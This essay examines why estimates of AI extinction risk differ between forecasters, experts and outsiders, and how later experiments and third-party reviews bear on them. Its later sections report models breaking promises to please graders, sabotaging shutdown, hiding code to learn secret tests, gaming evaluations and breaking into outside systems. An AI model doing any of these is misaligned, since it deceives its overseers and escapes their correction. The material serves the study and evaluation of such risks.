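Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events over a year or two, were much less worried about AI than AI researchers were. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. Participants made forecasts, debated them, and earned rewards for reasoning that helped others predict well. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters. Excluding answers of zero, the highest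 superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest.

Between April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Open Philanthropy paid for the project. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant subjects, and Open Philanthropy staff and other effective altruists had recommended them. For eight weeks the two sides read, wrote and argued by video. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

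Neither group changed its estimates much. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4.

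Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their disagreement. They mostly agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human ability, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by about 2045, while the sceptics expected this around 2450.

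The Forecasting Research Institute traced much of this disagreement to general habits of thought. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust arguments with many steps. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable in that time.

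Participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. METR grew out of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, so the sceptics were prepared to learn from a test by people inside the network, although the network's theoretical arguments had not persuaded them.

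Both sides also said they would revise their estimates if their own peers did, which is some of the most direct evidence that they relied on colleagues they trusted. The institute thought they would do so probably because they would take their peers' change of mind as a sign of new evidence, and only partly because they wanted to fit in. Either reason would make people on the same side more likely to make the same errors.

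### Estimates from 2026

People who work on the problem remain much more worried than the typical AI researcher was in 2023. In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, 59 attendees put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 at a median of 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, promoted essays by prominent members of the same circle, and then polled them. The organisers accepted that this could have had some effect, but thought many attendees had answered before reading the essays.

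Researchers from the company teams also still differ. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) collects several estimates that followed Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or slows it down.

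People without any training in alignment can also be worried about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard event whose audience answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced since the survey, but much of the difference probably came from who chose to attend.

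*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 models from 33 developers, and the typical answer was about 10%. These answers are far from independent, because the models learned from much of the same text, probably including reports of the human surveys. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, all 241 answers together would be as informative as about 1.25 independent ones.

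### How earlier forecasts have fared

No one can yet score a forecast of extinction by 2100, but the same people also made shorter-term forecasts, and most underestimated AI. AI Impacts' respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in a top mathematics journal, and 27 years to solve a famous open problem like those that carry a Millennium Prize. AI did both in about three years. Klainerman cites a collection of manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, and a newspaper interview in which mathematicians said the company had "annihilated" their field.

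The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had given an average probability of 25% to what happened, and the superforecasters 10%. The biggest surprise was that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

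Jacob Steinhardt, one of the advisers who reviewed MIRI for Open Philanthropy, found something similar when he tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated the scores. By the second year the AI experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

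Superforecasters have since come to expect faster AI progress. In a survey that began in April 2026, they typically expected AI to succeed by 2028 on at least 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. AI experts typically expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

This record weakens one of the sceptics' main reasons for not worrying, that large changes usually come slowly, but it doesn't show that the people worried about extinction are right. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, partly because both groups expected too much of green technology. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on those questions and how dangerous they thought AI was. The failed forecasts were about AI's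 capabilities, while much of the dispute is about what AI would try to do and whether people could stop it.

### What could explain the gap

The main results, from most to least worried, are:

| Who answered | Year | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger's respondents | 2021 | A drastically worse future because AI doesn't do what its users want | 30% |
| Summit attendees | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
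| Concerned side of the exchange | 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 20% |
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's respondents | 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% |
| AI Impacts' respondents | 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
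| Sceptical side of the exchange | 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 0.12% |

Part of the gap comes from differences between the questions. A future could be drastically worse than it might have been without anybody dying, so Bensinger's 30% and the superforecasters' 0.38% don't measure the same thing. But the summit and AI Impacts questions had almost the same wording, and their median answers differ by a factor of five.

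Selection clearly explains some of the rest. Its effect can be large even when people only have to attend one event, as with the Harvard audience.

Greater knowledge may also explain part of the difference. Grace and colleagues noticed that AI researchers who had thought more about the risks seemed to give higher estimates. But selection would produce the same pattern, since worried people think about risks more. The 2023 exchange is the best evidence that knowledge isn't the whole explanation, because the sceptics spent 80 hours on the subject and learned to state the case for worry, but remained unpersuaded.

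A shared error among the concerned group would also produce high estimates. It could come from their trust in arguments with many steps, because people who accept the same chain of reasoning will all be wrong if one step fails. The superforecasters could share an error too. They earned their title on short-term questions, where betting that little will change is often a good strategy. In the tournament, a simple rule that predicted no change did better than the typical individual forecaster. Eighty people chosen for success at such questions may all underestimate the chance of something unprecedented, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than eighty independent judgements would be.

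Better data could separate these explanations:

| What to collect | If selection explains the gap | If greater knowledge does | If shared error does |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's estimates before they enter the field, and again some years later | High from the start | Low at first, then rising | Low at first, then rising |
| Estimates from outsiders chosen at random to study the subject for months, with teachers from both sides | Little change | A rise towards the field's estimates | Little change, or a rise that good critics can reverse |
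| Forecasts of how AI systems will behave, scored afterwards | No special accuracy | Insiders more accurate than outsiders | Insiders wrong on the same questions, in the same direction |

People who left the field would be especially informative, since surveys of current members miss them. Superforecasters who now expect faster progress would be too. If expecting slow progress was their real reason for giving extinction such a low probability, their estimates of the danger should have risen as well.

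Most of the short-term questions from the 2023 exchange will have answers by 2030. The institute could then check whether the concerned participants tended to miss the same questions, and whether the sceptics did. With only 11 people on each side, this would give a rough estimate of the correlation between their errors, which is currently a guess.

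## Evidence from outside the network and from AI systems themselves

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for doing much of the work that made deep learning possible. None of them belonged to the four groups. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio began to warn that people might lose control of AI, while LeCun kept saying that they wouldn't. Hinton and Bengio look like good outside witnesses because they knew the technology well and had built their careers on it. How much their agreement adds depends on whether they got their concerns from the four groups.

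### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton left Google in May 2023. Fortune (2023) quotes him saying that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. One reason was that copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then pool what they have learned by combining the changes to their weights. People have to explain things to each other, which is far slower. According to another report by Fortune (2023), Hinton wanted to discuss safety without worrying about how it affected Google's business.

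He had accepted part of the argument long before. In 2023 he said he knew of no case in which less intelligent things controlled more intelligent ones (The Decoder, 2023). He had told The New Yorker almost the same thing in 2015, for a profile of Nick Bostrom, but he didn't then expect human-level AI before 2070. So he mainly changed his mind about when the problem would arise.

Bengio told TIME that his reaction to ChatGPT was "visceral", and he needed months to adjust. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that he already knew some of the safety arguments from books and conversations. He took them seriously only when he began to wonder whether his children and grandchild would still have a life in ten or twenty years. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that he had been "wrong and short-sighted"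 to ignore the harmful uses of his research. Attachment to his work may have kept him from seeing a danger, but he could equally have overestimated it out of fear for his family.

Both men had encountered the alignment groups' ideas years earlier. They and LeCun signed the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, and Bengio and LeCun attended its Asilomar conference in 2017. Bengio endorsed Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2019. David Krueger, who co-wrote DeepMind's 2018 paper on reward modelling, was a doctoral student at Bengio's institute in Montreal. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio says he had been interested in the subject for about a decade.

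Because of this contact, Hinton and Bengio did not discover the danger independently. But both heard the arguments for years and carried on with their research, so no one could have assumed they would eventually agree. By Barnett's test, their agreement is therefore stronger evidence than that of a student who joined the field because of the same arguments. It is weaker evidence than two fully independent opinions, because Hinton and Bengio had worked together for decades and were reacting to the same few chatbots.

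They mainly added support for the first premise, that AI may exceed human ability this century. On the claim about power, Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* relied partly on the existing literature. He also gave an independent reason, that a few people who value intelligence above humanity might deliberately build an AI with the goal of preserving itself. His argument about safety rules is closer to Russell's. He argued that an AI that can't easily reach its goal within the rules will search for readings of them that allow the goal, much as a company's lawyers do with a tax code.

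Bengio has since joined the network. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that designs safer AI, with money from Open Philanthropy, Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and others. His change of mind in 2023 is therefore better evidence from outside the network than his later statements.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned after hosting a 2023 summit on AI safety. According to Bengio, the first version, in 2024, involved more than 70 experts and a panel from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. Fuller editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Britain's AI institute ran the secretariat, so the project did not depend on the donors who supported the alignment groups.

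The 2025 edition had a mix of contributors. Russell and Hinton were senior advisers, and the scientific lead, Sören Mindermann, had written a paper with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. The advisers also included Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who expects AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer AI Impacts' survey.

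The 2025 edition recorded disagreement about loss of control. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The report is better cited as evidence that informed people outside the four groups consider the question worth studying, and it is a misreading to cite it as agreement among a hundred experts that AI may cause a catastrophe.

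### Why LeCun remains unconvinced

LeCun had similar early contact with the field to Bengio but reached the opposite conclusion. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals, and that intelligence alone would not give a machine that desire.

Russell answered LeCun on Facebook with a version of his coffee robot example, in which a machine rewarded only for fetching coffee would resist being switched off even though it had no desire to dominate anyone. LeCun replied that designers would have to be extraordinarily stupid to give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell's point, more than three years before publicly changing his own mind.

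LeCun also thinks that large language models understand too little about the physical world to reach human-level intelligence. He compares demands for safety guarantees now to demands for safe jet engines before anyone had built one. Engineers made jets reliable by building them, finding faults and fixing them, and he expects AI to become reliable in the same way. At the end of 2025 he left Meta and started a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to build a different kind of AI system, which he expects to control by putting limits into its objectives.

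His low opinion of language models looks much weaker now that systems built on them have solved famous mathematical problems, but his argument about motives doesn't depend on it. Bengio and LeCun also disagree about the burden of proof. Bengio wants very strong evidence of safety before companies build machines smarter than people, because the potential loss is so large. LeCun sees no sense in proving the safety of a machine that nobody yet knows how to design.

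The difficulty with LeCun's answer to Russell is that engineers don't write a neural network's aims into it. They reward certain behaviour in training, and the network may learn something else that earns the same reward. Experiments can show whether this happens.

### What trained models do

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually another program, scores a model's work. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that pursues high scores behaves like one that pursues the developers' aims. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception.

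They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. From these, one copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish some coding work. The team used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run without safety training:

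| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts. The last column gives the odds of breaking the promise in the first case divided by the odds in the second. The documents didn't teach the late version to lie, because it already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it saw any of them. It became strikingly honest once it had learned that honesty would score well.

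In earlier trials, a model that learned only what the grader liked might have changed its behaviour to please users, assuming that they liked the same thing. The experiment therefore had to set the grader's preferences against those of the users or developers to rule out this explanation.

The promise experiment extended a simpler one about coding style. Højmark and colleagues had started with choices such as single or double quotation marks, because these have no right answer, come up in many coding tasks and are quick to measure. Before testing o3, they tried the method on models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leaders. In a set of short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. Across 14 coding tests, o3 increasingly sided with the grader as training continued, though more strongly in some tests than in others. Its choices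 between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed much less.

These results support the second premise, that ability doesn't bring good aims. They also fit the mechanism that worried Christiano in 2019, because training strengthened a habit that earned high scores whether or not it served the developers. They give much weaker support to the claim about power, because a model that aims for a high score may try only to satisfy its grader, and this one did not try to gain control of anything. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives its models before release.

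In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit whose director used to work at Anthropic, tested something closer to the claim about power. It gave models a few simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown and kept working. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs.

This looks very like Russell's coffee robot, but Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that conflicting instructions had confused the model. They repeated the experiment, told the model plainly that the shutdown took priority over the problems, and found no resistance. Palisade then ran a larger study, in which some models, including xAI's Grok 4, still interfered with shutdown after being clearly told not to. These experiments give the third premise modest support. Some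 models will disable an off-switch that would prevent them from finishing a task, but whether they do so depends heavily on small changes in wording, and none of the experiments found a general drive to gain power.

Other developers' models also take their graders into account. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, which found an internal pattern that represented the grader. Altering that pattern changed the model's behavior and reduced the reward it earned. METR, which tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to extract information about secret tests. The model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had examined with the same software.

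In 2026 several companies' models also broke into real outside systems during security tests. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some training to improve safety after a wave of incidents. Such incidents are harder to dismiss as products of an artificial test because the outside systems were real, but they are less useful for finding causes because nobody had set up a comparison in which only one thing changed.

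### Where researchers' beliefs still matter

An experiment's result depends less on its author's beliefs than a forecast does. If LeCun and Yudkowsky each ran the promise experiment on the same model with the same documents, they should get roughly the same percentages. Their forecasts of the chance of extinction would be very different, because each would rely on his own judgement.

Outsiders can repeat only part of the work by Højmark and colleagues, because OpenAI has not released the early and late versions of o3. It has released gpt-oss-120b, the model in which the team studied the effects of learning to cheat, so anyone with enough computing power can check that part. Siding with the grader changed that model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average before it learned to cheat and by 86 points afterwards.

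Researchers' beliefs affect which experiments they run. Those who worry about deception will look for it, and may publish one striking failure more readily than many dull successes. Two teams with the same worry may also build similar tests with the same flaw.

They affect interpretation as well, so two researchers who agree on an experiment's results can still disagree about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a worried researcher thinks a result like the broken promises is 90% likely if AI will eventually escape control, and 30% likely if it won't. By Bayes' rule, seeing the result triples that researcher's odds that AI will escape control. LeCun might think the result 90% likely in either case, because early versions of any technology have faults, and his odds would not change.

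Good behaviour is even harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised a direct question about graders and users as a test, and gave the answer they thought the testers wanted. Cotra similarly argues that models may score well on companies' safety tests because training taught them to do so without making them safer. The problem is real, but a researcher who counts bad behaviour as evidence of danger and good behaviour as evidence of concealment can't be proved wrong. A fair test needs a result, agreed in advance, that would make worried people worry less.

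### Who runs the tests

Much of the best-known work comes from three organisations close to the original groups. METR began in 2022 as a project at Christiano's Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI, led the project.

Buck Shlegeris, who had worked at MIRI, founded Redwood Research in 2021 with Nate Thomas and Bill Zito. Open Philanthropy was its main funder, with grants of $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022. Christiano sat on its early board. Redwood set up Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley for people working on AI safety.

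Apollo Research has fewer ties to the founders. Marius Hobbhahn, who had studied machine learning in Tübingen, started it with several colleagues in 2023. But Open Philanthropy gave it about $1.5 million that year, and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within effective altruism, was its first fiscal sponsor.

Governments fund their own AI institutes, so Britain's AI Security Institute can test models and publish its findings without foundation money. But the institutes have hired from the same pool of people. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, came from DeepMind and OpenAI, and Christiano held a similar post at the American institute.

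Universities offer more variety. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,780 papers on AI safety, 1,397 of them from the publications of 35 organisations and some individual researchers. The organisations include OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, METR, Redwood and MIRI, as well as groups at University College London and at Tsinghua University in Beijing. A university group isn't necessarily independent of the network, since the list also includes CHAI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The most useful replications would come from laboratories whose staff have no history with the four groups and would gain as much from a negative result as from a positive one.

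### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's dealings with Anthropic show how well one part of the network can criticise another. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was very little risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that led to catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky, one of its four authors, had run Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, formerly of MIRI, helped review it inside the company, and METR (2025) reviewed it from outside.

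METR became more critical over successive reports. In March 2026, it disagreed with Anthropic mainly about whether the company's tests were sensitive enough to detect a misaligned model (METR 2026). In May, it found that another report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research (METR 2026).

One of the eight claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) was that the company's models were very unlikely to have a severe, widespread misalignment that it had missed. Anthropic based this claim on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to produce misaligned models, and tests of the current ones. It also raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

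In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

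METR criticised a company with which it had close ties. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that those ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a business. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, where some of those employees also have desks. It takes no money from the companies but accepts free access to their models. It had about 35 employees in September 2026, while Anthropic had thousands. Gyges also notes that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't withdraw its regulator's.

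These ties are a good reason to worry that METR might be too gentle with Anthropic. They matter less to the question of whether the field exaggerates the danger, where METR would probably be biased toward overstating it. METR's main complaint was that Anthropic had too little evidence for its reassurances. A reviewer who already thinks AI could be catastrophic is well placed to notice that, but less likely to notice when a report overestimates a threat. METR's agreement that the present risk is low is stronger evidence, because its staff had no obvious wish to reach that conclusion.

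Critics within the field have a similar limitation. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 safety experts in 2023 and 2024, records complaints that the field was too insular and had too little independent thought. Two of the experts explicitly rejected the usual story in which a misaligned AI takes over. But all 17 were at least partly persuaded that AI posed an existential risk.

Secrecy makes it hard for anyone further away to do better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR listed what it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.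 Outside readers can't choose between those interpretations without seeing the evidence, so they have to rely on METR's judgement.
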